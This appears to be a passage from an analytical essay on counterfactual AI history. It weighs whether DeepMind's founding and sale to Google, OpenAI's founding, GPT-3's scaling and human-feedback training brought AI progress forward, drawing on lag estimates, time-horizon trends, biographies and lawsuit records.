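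Estimates for cybersecurity vary more. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported Epoch's October 2026 result for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). These figures suggest that open models are further behind on hacking than in general. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February 2026 on cybersecurity but only one from December 2025 overall.

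The measured lag depends on the choice of test at least as much as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag is probably more accurate. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so R1 is a poor guide to how fast followers usually catch up.

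The gap between closed labs is more useful for judging whether a leading lab was replaceable, because another closed lab would usually take over the lead. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch's index. If either company had vanished that month, the best available model would have been about as good as before. But this covers only the immediate loss, and leaves out what the other labs had learned from the missing company over the years and how hard they had worked to keep up with it.

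### Copying and parallel discovery

Suppose a follower matches an advance L months after the leader, and would have needed G more months if it had learned nothing from the leader. Without the leader, the advance would have arrived L + G months later than it did. Researchers can look up L but have to estimate G.

GPT-3 shows how large G can be. If OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or its earlier work on scaling, Cottier thinks another developer would have discovered the model's abilities or the scaling laws about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. If DeepMind had made the discovery and then taken the same seven months to build Gopher, it would have finished 13 months after GPT-3, with a range of 8 to 25 months. The delay might have been shorter. Irving recalled that colleagues at DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3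 added "an organizational push".

Followers save time mainly by knowing that something works, which a company reveals by selling a product even if it keeps the code secret. The details in published papers help less, at least for a rich company. Cottier estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's settings, such as its size and learning rate, saves someone replicating the model about 8% of the computing. The lack of public training code delayed Meta by roughly two weeks and the research collective EleutherAI by two months.

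Labs still think their secrets are worth protecting. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Staff who change employers take such knowledge with them, as the builders of GPT-3 did when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

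A follower can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation. This saves some of the expense of finding good answers through trial and error. If distillation shortens the lag, it is especially weak evidence that the leader was replaceable, because without the leader's model there would have been no answers to train on.

R1 was partly a copy and partly independent work. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead, so DeepSeek couldn't simply collect it. But OpenAI disclosed when it announced o1 that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. That let DeepSeek spend money on the approach with much more confidence.

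The clearest case of parallel work is from July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had earned a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The announcements came two days apart, which was too little time for either company to have built its system in response to the other's. Chatbots were also developed in parallel. DeepMind had described its chatbot Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out, and Google and Anthropic both had unreleased chatbots.

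These cases show that a particular step didn't depend on one company, given everything that had come before it, but they can't show the same for the earlier steps. Both Olympiad teams had seen o1 and the results of years of scaling, and were working on a contest whose date everyone knew. The parallel cases become clearer after 2021, which fits the earlier evidence that several people make the same discovery mainly when its value is already obvious.

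### The trend test

A decision that changed the pace of AI should soon produce either a jump in a long-run measure of progress, if it brought capabilities forward once, or a bend in the trend, if it changed how fast they improve. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

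Time horizons doubled about every 196 days, or seven months, between 2019 and 2025. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January 2026, the doubling time came out the same, although the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. (On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling makes a straight line.)

The doubling time can convert a lag into a difference in ability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every d months, a model s months ahead can handle tasks 2^(s/d) times as long. For example, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

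The same formula shows why the trend test can't settle the dispute over ChatGPT. Suppose its release brought every later capability forward by four weeks, the top of Christiano's range for AGI. With a doubling time of 28 weeks, horizons would have been 2^(4/28), or 1.10, times as long as without the release. If it brought them forward by 16 weeks, the top of Habryka's range, horizons would have been 1.49 times as long. Single releases raise the record by more than that. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier. A full year's acceleration would multiply horizons by 3.6, which would be easier to see if there were several models on either side of ChatGPT's release.

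There are hardly any data points for the early decisions. The only models from before 2023 that METR carried over into its updated trend were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI built all three, so a straight line through them can't show that AI would have advanced at the same rate without OpenAI. DeepMind and OpenAI were both founded before the series began.

Training compute is a slightly better way to judge GPT-3. OpenAI trained it with about ten times the compute that Epoch's trend for language models would have predicted at the time. But other models had been just as far above the trend, including Meena, a chatbot that Google described in January 2020. GPT-3's compute was unusually high for its date, but that alone doesn't show that the model changed the field's course.

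*METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and that Epoch's capability index also sped up in early 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported rapid improvement in public models.

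The bend has at least two plausible causes. Companies needed a year or more to turn the money that followed ChatGPT into chips and data centres, so faster progress in 2024 is about what one would expect if the release had mattered. But developers were also learning to train reasoning models that year, which might have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September, several months after Epoch's index had begun to speed up, but the bend is hard to date that precisely with so few models. Timing alone is weak evidence of what caused the bend, since it also came a few months after OpenAI's board fired Altman.

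Progress may have sped up again since October 2025, but this time no single decision stands out as the cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing research. If so, any decision that sped up the development of capable models before 2025 may also have made this research help available sooner.

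These trends depend on the tests used to measure them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same improvement in ability, so a curve that speeds up on one scale may be straight on another.

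That objection is weaker for a sudden bend. Changing to another smooth scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor, so if the rate of progress suddenly doubled on one scale, it also doubled on the other. A gradual acceleration, however, can appear on one scale and not on another. Researchers would need many models released close together to tell a sudden bend from a gradual acceleration, and they have had that only in the last few years.

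A smooth curve is some evidence against a large, sudden change in the years with plenty of data. It also gives mild support to the structural view if the lead passes from lab to lab while the curve stays smooth. But it can't show that the slope would have been the same without a particular decision. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth looks steady, but the series begins more than a year after ChatGPT's release. If the release persuaded companies to start buying chips at that rate, every point in the series already includes its effect, so the series would show no change in slope.

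## Would AI have developed differently without DeepMind?

AI would probably have taken a different direction without DeepMind, but it is much less clear that progress would have been slower. The company had no obvious substitute when it started in 2010. By the time Google bought it in 2014, several rich buyers wanted its work. The best evidence on both points is who was willing to pay for DeepMind and when.

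Much of that evidence comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and spoke to about a hundred other people, though not to Altman. He plainly admires Hassabis, and a biographer has some reason to find his subject indispensable, so his judgements need checking against prices and dates.

### One investor in 2010

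JPT's *DeepMind and Google* recounts that Hassabis gave a talk in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a meeting for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence. Legg already knew this community. According to *Book Review*, a critical essay on Mallaby's biography, he introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel was a strong chess player, so Hassabis began by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis made his pitch there.

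Thiel invested about $2 million for half the company, Mallaby said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. "There was no plan B", he added, because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. The price supports his claim, since it valued the whole company at about $4 million, and founders with a second bidder could have held out for more. Less than four years later, Google bought the company for about 160 times that valuation.

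Thiel was therefore much harder to replace than any investor in AI would be today. DeepMind might still have existed without him, since Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on AI risk, was another important early investor, and Musk bought a small stake. But Tallinn belonged to the same circle as Yudkowsky, and Musk met Hassabis through Thiel, so their investments are weak evidence that anyone outside this small network would have funded DeepMind.

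The smallest change to this history would be Thiel declining to invest in DeepMind. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens and had already started one company, so he would probably have kept trying. He might have had to wait for funding until 2012, when a program called AlexNet changed investors' minds. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto had built it to recognise images, using a neural network trained on graphics chips, and it won the field's most competitive contest by an unprecedented margin. Technology companies began competing to hire people who understood the method. On this account, Thiel's investment gave DeepMind a head start of two or three years.

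Even then, DeepMind had trouble raising money. By late 2012 Thiel had declined to invest more, and his partners kept asking where the product was. Hassabis was soon spending half his time in California looking for funds. A founder starting from nothing in 2012 might have had trouble too, so the estimate of two or three years looks a little low.

### The part played by people worried about AI risk

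Yudkowsky feared that advanced AI would be catastrophic, yet his introduction helped fund a company that set out to build it. Habryka made a broader version of this point in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a set of messages he and a colleague published in 2023 explaining why they were closing a Berkeley workspace for people working on such risks. He thought AI safety ideas and the communities around them played a "pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought this had a large effect on AGI timelines, though he was unsure about the details.

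The evidence is stronger for DeepMind than for OpenAI. DeepMind's origins can be traced through a chain of introductions and early investments. For OpenAI, one sceptical reader could recall only conferences where important people had talked, and thought this fell far short of showing that the company would not otherwise exist. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI, but in 2017, too late to explain its founding.

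In the discussion that followed, guesses about the total speed-up varied widely. One commenter recalled Habryka suggesting that it was perhaps more than a decade, rather than 6 to 48 months. Someone replied that an average of a decade was "quite extreme" and put the probability of a speed-up of more than ten years at about 3%. Somebody else guessed five years, and another participant had thought people meant 10 to 40 years. None of them calculated these numbers from data.

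The guesses also cover the communities' whole influence, and it isn't obvious how much of that is due to DeepMind. Removing DeepMind might remove most of the effect if its founding led to OpenAI and then Anthropic, but its share could be small if Musk and Altman would have started a lab anyway.

The commenter who suggested a decade also gave the most useful argument against it, a version of the overhang argument. Without these communities, serious work on AGI might have begun ten years later, but people would still have bought powerful graphics cards for video games, so by 2023 a latecomer could have bought almost the same hardware as in the real world. The commenter therefore expected a ten-year delay at the start to delay AGI itself by less than four years.

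The commenter doubted that a lack of insight was the main limit on progress, because researchers seemed to have made much of it by trying things out on better hardware. The commenter also expected the latecomers to care even less about safety. If so, the early start made AI development somewhat more cautious but also brought it forward by a few years.

Deep learning was also taking off independently of DeepMind. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's memoir, describes it around 2012 as a fringe topic that only a handful of groups studied, although the evidence that it worked was already there for people who could see it. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern recalls that after AlexNet the technique spread from field to field and improved as networks grew, and that people were already talking about training networks with a billion parameters. Hinton's group in Toronto did its work without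 DeepMind's help. Another commenter on the Lightcone post listed people who would have worked on AI regardless of the safety community, including Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Hassabis.

AlexNet is good evidence that neural networks would have spread without DeepMind. It is weaker evidence that another company would have aimed at AGI, because most firms could make enough money from recognising photographs. Still, DeepMind's main achievement before the end of 2013 was a program that played Atari games, so losing its first three years could hardly have delayed AGI by a decade. A delay of several years would have to come mostly from losing DeepMind's influence on what other people did.

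### Four possible owners

The sale to Google in January 2014 was a second decision, with real alternatives. The race to hire researchers had pushed up salaries, and DeepMind was running short of money. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had taken notice of the company after Musk boasted to him about owning a stake in it.

DeepMind needed computing power as well as money for salaries. Its programs learned by trial and error, which can take millions of attempts, and harder problems generally need more. When Musk tried to buy the company, Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power. Google had it and could promise more.

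But access to compute doesn't explain why Hassabis preferred Google to Facebook, which also had plenty of computers and offered more money. According to Mallaby, Mark Zuckerberg told Hassabis over dinner that he wanted to put AI at the centre of Facebook. When Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg was just as excited about those. Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more important AI was. By this account, Hassabis ruled out Musk over access to compute, and Facebook partly because of his impression of Zuckerberg at that dinner.

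Hassabis had gone to the dinner partly to hurry Google along, so the smallest change that would have led Facebook to buy DeepMind is hesitation by Google. Google would still have had its other AI lab, Google Brain, and the researchers who invented the transformer, so language models might have developed on much the same schedule. The difference would have come after ChatGPT, when Google merged Brain with DeepMind to catch up. Without DeepMind, Google would have had fewer people for that effort, and Facebook would have had more.

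A sale to Musk could have changed more, because he helped found OpenAI after failing to buy DeepMind. If he had owned DeepMind, he would have had little reason to start a rival. However, he would have had to find a lot of money for computing every year, and DeepMind might have achieved less under him.

Independence looks like the least realistic alternative. Mallaby estimates that Google came to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research. Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to leave Google and persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). At Mallaby's figure, that would have paid for about one year of research. Lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years without success. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enormous sums without belonging to a technology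 giant, but they raised most of that money after language models had begun to impress investors, whereas DeepMind in 2014 could show them a program that played Breakout.

### Games and proteins

Google gave Hassabis unusual freedom. He kept the lab in London and could pursue more or less whatever he liked, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. He used that freedom mainly to pursue deep reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with trial and error. Mallaby regards this combination as DeepMind's particular strength from 2012 on.

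The board game Go suited this approach because players can't search through all the possibilities. There are more than 46 million ways to play the first three moves alone. AlphaGo initially learned from human games, and in 2016 it became the first program to beat a world champion (Hassabis and Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, 2026). A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing millions of games against itself and became much stronger than any person.

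Facebook was working on Go at the same time. Its program Darkforest also used a neural network, but in early 2016 it played only as well as a strong amateur. DeepMind had a large lead over its nearest rival, but another program would surely have beaten the best human players eventually, perhaps within a few years, since the basic methods were public and at least one other rich company was interested.

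AlphaFold had more competitors. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which matters because drugs work by fitting onto proteins. Researchers knew only a few hundred thousand structures, too few for ordinary training, but they had billions of sequences. Amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together as a species evolves, so comparing related sequences gives clues about the shape. Academic groups had used such clues for years before DeepMind fed them into a transformer.

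Hassabis's decision to continue the AlphaFold project is one of the clearest cases of a single person's choice changing what DeepMind achieved. After two years, DeepMind's system was better than every academic team's, and the head of the project wanted to declare victory. He thought it was impossible to reach the accuracy that drug designers needed. Hassabis heard plenty of new ideas in the team's meetings and concluded that there was more to try. He put somebody else in charge, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy.

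Without DeepMind, biologists might have waited only a few more years for protein structure predictions comparable to AlphaFold 2's. In July 2021, about seven months after DeepMind announced its results, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Baker's group had seen those results and an outline of DeepMind's method, so it would probably have needed longer alone.

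None of this did much to bring forward the first chatbots. The one notable link is a 2017 paper, led by Christiano and co-authored by Legg, that used human preferences to train programs to play games and control simulated robots. This was an early step towards RLHF. Reinforcement learning became central again when labs began training reasoning models in 2024. DeepMind's early work probably helped there, but by then OpenAI and many universities had years of experience with the same methods.

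### Slow to scale language models

DeepMind was much less important to scaling up language models, the step that mattered most for chatbots. As Cottier's account of GPT-3 showed, DeepMind had the chips and engineers but underestimated the value of scaling. Around 2019 its leaders looked down on OpenAI's approach as engineering by brute force. Axios credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists worry less about revenue, but that freedom may have been a disadvantage here, because a lab under more pressure to sell something might have taken language models seriously sooner.

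DeepMind may even have slowed the arrival of chatbots by drawing talented researchers into games and biology. But many of them would have worked on similar problems at universities, and DeepMind did eventually contribute to scaling. In 2022 it trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that developers had been making their models too large for the data. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better with a similar amount of training compute. Every lab that read DeepMind's paper could then train better models on the same chips, although others would probably have noticed the mistake before long.

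When ChatGPT became popular, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is war". Google merged its two labs under him in 2023, and by Mallaby's reckoning they overtook OpenAI in two and a half years. The lead did not last. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive after model delays and a string of departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He became chairman, and some employees wondered whether he was leaving, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

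Days later, *Book Review* predicted a "slow slide into irrelevance" for the lab. By late October the lab's Gemini 4 Argon had matched the September score of Anthropic's best model. The lab presumably began work on Argon while Hassabis was in charge, so the result can't show how it will do without him. But by 2026 Google DeepMind had thousands of people and Google's money, and its progress no longer depended on one founder as it had in 2010.

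### The single project and the safety board

Hassabis had hoped there would be no race. He imagined the best AI researchers working together on one careful project, perhaps in a secluded research centre. People sometimes compared the idea to the Manhattan Project. A team that was far ahead could slow down near the end without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake it.

He also didn't entirely trust Google to control such a project. During the sale he bargained for an oversight committee to make sure DeepMind's technology was used safely and ethically. He invited Musk to join, partly to soothe him after the failed bid. The committee met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and backed OpenAI later that year. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

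Suleyman was especially keen on an independent board and kept pressing Google for one. DeepMind also tried for a long time to separate from Google, partly because a company that owns a lab can overrule its safety board. Both efforts failed. DeepMind has no such board today, and Google sells military technology to the US government.

A better safety board meeting at SpaceX might have delayed OpenAI, but it could hardly have secured a single, common AI project. Google and Facebook had already competed to buy DeepMind, the company Hassabis wanted at the centre of that project, and companies had been bidding for researchers since AlexNet. Hassabis would have needed all of them to give up their own labs, along with any government or start-up that entered the field later. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, and the early bidding for DeepMind gives his view some support.

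## Did founding OpenAI bring large language models forward?

Founding OpenAI probably brought large language models forward, but the decision to train GPT-3 seems to have mattered more. The speed-up from the founding looks smaller than the three to seven years one critic has guessed.

OpenAI's founders didn't set out to speed up AI development. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By Altman's reasoning, a new lab would change who controlled AI but not when it arrived. This overlooks the possibility that a second lab would make both labs move faster.

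### How close OpenAI came to another fate

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders wanted far more money than donors were giving them. They and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit structure, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, but they couldn't agree on who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and a major shareholder. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned him by email that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. Musk replied that he'd had enough, according to Axios. OpenAI rejected his terms in September 2017.

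According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk told the others in January 2018 that they would certainly fail unless they merged with Tesla, his car company. In another email, he endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI use Tesla as its "cash cow". Entrepreneur reports that he called Tesla the only path that could "hold a candle to Google", and thought that even with Tesla the chances were small. He left in February, saying that OpenAI's probability of success was zero and that he would build AGI at Tesla.

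In December 2018, Musk told his former colleagues at OpenAI that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He had a point about money. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

By the minimal-rewrite rule, these episodes make better counterfactuals than a world in which nobody founds OpenAI. They happened just before OpenAI turned to language. Alec Radford, a researcher there, published the first GPT model in June 2018, four months after Musk left. If Tesla had absorbed the lab that winter, its staff might have spent the next two years on self-driving cars, or Sutskever and Brockman might have gone to Google. Either would probably have delayed GPT-2 and GPT-3. It is harder to guess what would have happened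 if Musk had won control without a merger. He saw earlier than most people that OpenAI would need billions of dollars and might have raised the money sooner, but he might not have spent it on language models.

Much of this record comes from people who were suing each other. OpenAI published Musk's emails in response to his lawsuit, and complained that he had quoted Brockman's private journal out of context. But the emails were written years before ChatGPT made the company valuable.

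### The trial of 2026

Musk sued in February 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued after the statute of limitations expired. Musk testified that he had discovered the full extent of the change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that its for-profit arm and Microsoft's first $1 billion had been public knowledge since 2019, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge had indicated that she would very likely follow it. Musk vowed to appeal.

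The jurors therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and such a ruling wouldn't have settled whether AI would have developed more slowly without the company. The trial's documents are useful here, though. In a journal entry from November 2017, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to its non-profit structure if it became a benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) a few months later, as The Next Web recounts. The leaders were already preparing to give up that structure, so lack of money was shaping the lab's plans well before anyone proposed GPT-3.

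### Founding the lab

"Founding OpenAI" usually refers to at least four decisions: starting the lab in 2015, partnering with Microsoft in 2019, training GPT-3, and investing in human feedback. Other people could have made each decision, though not the same people in each case.

The obvious substitute for OpenAI was Google Brain, where Sutskever had worked before. Its researchers helped invent the transformer in 2017. In January 2018 a Google team used one to write Wikipedia-style articles one token at a time, which is essentially how GPT works. That October Google published BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. BERT was good at classifying text and helping with web searches but poor at writing, and much of the field followed its approach for the next year or two. DeepMind was focused on games and proteins. Facebook's AI lab had strong language researchers, but its chief scientist,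 Yann LeCun, doubted that making language models larger would lead to real scientific advances.

Without OpenAI, the technology would still have existed, but it would have lacked somebody who treated text prediction as a route to AGI. That view was unpopular even inside OpenAI. Radford's first model attracted little attention, and according to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about the company, many of his colleagues were sceptical about language until GPT-2. Radford might have done the same work at Google with more chips, but he might also have had trouble getting them, because he would have been competing with teams whose results were already useful to Google.

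### Turning to Microsoft

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the non-profit, with a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By Hao's account, Bill Gates was the last important sceptic. A program that played the video game Dota 2 and a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube hadn't impressed him, because he wanted an assistant that could read books and answer questions. In April a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

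GPT-3 would have been very hard to pay for without the deal. Cottier estimates that its computing cost $49 million, more than a third of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised from donors as a non-profit, and those donations also had to cover salaries. The deal gave OpenAI access to a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot for one model.

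Google Brain, DeepMind and Facebook's lab needed no such deal because their parent companies already owned the computers. So although OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, the field could have advanced without it if one of the richer labs had chosen to spend its own. But a Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for an expensive technology without first explaining exactly what it would be good for.

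The partnership had a clearer effect on the direction of AI. Microsoft had fallen behind Google in search, and the partnership gave it a model it could use to challenge Google. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, praised OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) but wanted governments to stop Microsoft from training large models at all, because he thought it had released its chatbot recklessly. Someone replied that Microsoft could do this only because OpenAI had partnered with it, and that the result was fairly predictable. That seems right. OpenAI's leaders had few other ways to raise a billion dollars, but they chose to share their models with a company that had strong reasons to race Google.

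### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant raises the same question on a smaller scale. If the $30 million is part of the $135 million that donors gave, it was more than a fifth of the total. People who worry about AI risk have argued about whether the grant helped OpenAI survive long enough to win over Microsoft.

One side put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to get going without the grant at effectively zero, arguing that it would have run short of money and sought investors sooner. The other side answered that such research is unpredictable, like drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors, $105 million gives a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵), and another $30 million raises it to 74%. If OpenAI could have had access to $1 billion, the grant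 would have made almost no difference, because success would have been nearly certain without it.

The sceptics cited the founding donors' pledge of up to $1 billion, but the donors paid only a fraction of it, and Musk left within a year of the grant. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI research lab, made a better objection. Vicarious's investors had funded each round because somebody liked the story and saw modest progress, so OpenAI would have needed only a small success to raise the next $30 million. With founders as well known as Altman and Sutskever, it could probably have done so. The nine-point difference in the urn example therefore looks more like an upper limit than a best guess.

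The grant also came with a seat on OpenAI's board. One critic thinks the endorsement was worth more to OpenAI than the cash, because it helped with recruitment and discouraged people worried about AI risk from attacking the company. If so, the grant mainly affected who worked at OpenAI and who oversaw it.

### Scaling GPT-2 into GPT-3

Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, wanted to use all 10,000 of the new chips on one language model. According to Hao, many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued for growing the models more gradually. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman supported him. If two or three of these people had thought differently, OpenAI could have built a much smaller model.

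Other companies were already scaling up too, though more slowly than OpenAI. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters when OpenAI announced it in February 2019. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion that August, Google had one with 11 billion by October, and Microsoft had one with 17 billion by the following February, an elevenfold increase in a year. At that rate, someone else would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did.

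This is some of the best evidence that GPT-3 was replaceable, because all these models came before it. But GPT-2 had probably encouraged some of the growth, so the figures show what might have happened without GPT-3 rather than without OpenAI. The trend might also have stalled once managers had to approve tens of millions of dollars for a single model, because each tenfold increase costs much more than the last.

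Their response to GPT-3 suggests that many of them would have hesitated. Even after seeing the model, Google's leaders turned down a proposal from Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, according to Hao. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources without success and had to assemble what they could. The large Chinese companies added language models to their other projects without making them a priority, although Huawei announced one with 200 billion parameters in April 2021. Hao concludes that nobody else, in Silicon Valley or elsewhere, put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT.

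But several rival managers were willing to spend what GPT-3 had cost, even though they wouldn't risk their companies on language models. DeepMind had trained Gopher by the end of 2020, and Google trained a much larger model in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

### Investing in human feedback

OpenAI began working on human feedback before it had a language model worth training. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the 2017 prototype he built with Radford's help, and then set aside, used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. Irving, who arrived at about the same time, was more convinced that language was the right place to start. He also wanted to go beyond simple feedback by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. His team had to build much of its own software for training large language models while others were working on GPT-2.

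Each project gave OpenAI a reason to pursue the other. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values, so a safety project was one of the reasons for making the models bigger. An analyst who imagines OpenAI without its investment in feedback therefore can't assume that it would still have trained GPT-3 on the same date.

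Human feedback clearly improved the product. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But other labs were developing alternatives. Google researchers showed in 2021 that a model trained on many tasks written as instructions became much better at following new ones. For its chatbot LaMDA, Google paid people to rate answers, then trained the model to predict the ratings and discard its worst answers. DeepMind had co-written the original 2017 paper on human preferences and later hired Irving. Some version of the technique would very likely have reached chatbots without OpenAI, perhaps a year or two later and in a cruder form.

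### Three to seven years

The estimate of three to seven years comes from a reply to Critch, who had called OpenAI a net-positive influence because its products let the public discuss AI in concrete terms. The commenter thought OpenAI was better than most companies that might have taken its place, perhaps at the 90th percentile, but not by enough to make up for the lost time.

They argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that OpenAI made two unusual bets, on scaling GPT-2 into GPT-3 and on RLHF, that few organisations could have tried either, and that fewer still would have done so soon. They used ChatGPT as the benchmark because they thought that was when the world noticed the technology, after which building larger models was an obvious step. They described the figure as "just my eyeballing", said it was "not a very confident number" and asked for better-informed estimates.

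Cottier's figures for GPT-3 allow a rough check. His central estimate is that a comparable model would have arrived 13 months later without OpenAI's publications. OpenAI took 30 months to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. A rival that took equally long would have launched its chatbot in late 2023, 13 months after ChatGPT. For the delay to reach three years, the rival would have needed 53 months to get from its model to a chatbot. It would still have needed 41 months if its model had arrived 25 months late, the top of Cottier's range.

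Judging by its own models, Google could have moved faster than that. Its chatbot Meena came before GPT-3, so Google was working on conversation independently. It announced LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, in May 2021. In April 2022 it published PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times as many as GPT-3. The commenter accepted that PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world for a time.

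LaMDA and PaLM both followed GPT-3, so Google might have built them later or smaller without it. Google also didn't turn either into a public chatbot before ChatGPT, which is the best argument for a long delay. But the commenter can't rely much on this argument, because they also thought that almost any company with such a model would have released it and that Google's restraint was unlikely to last. If companies have such strong reasons to release chatbots, a long delay would have to come mostly from slower technical progress, and Google's technology was not years behind.

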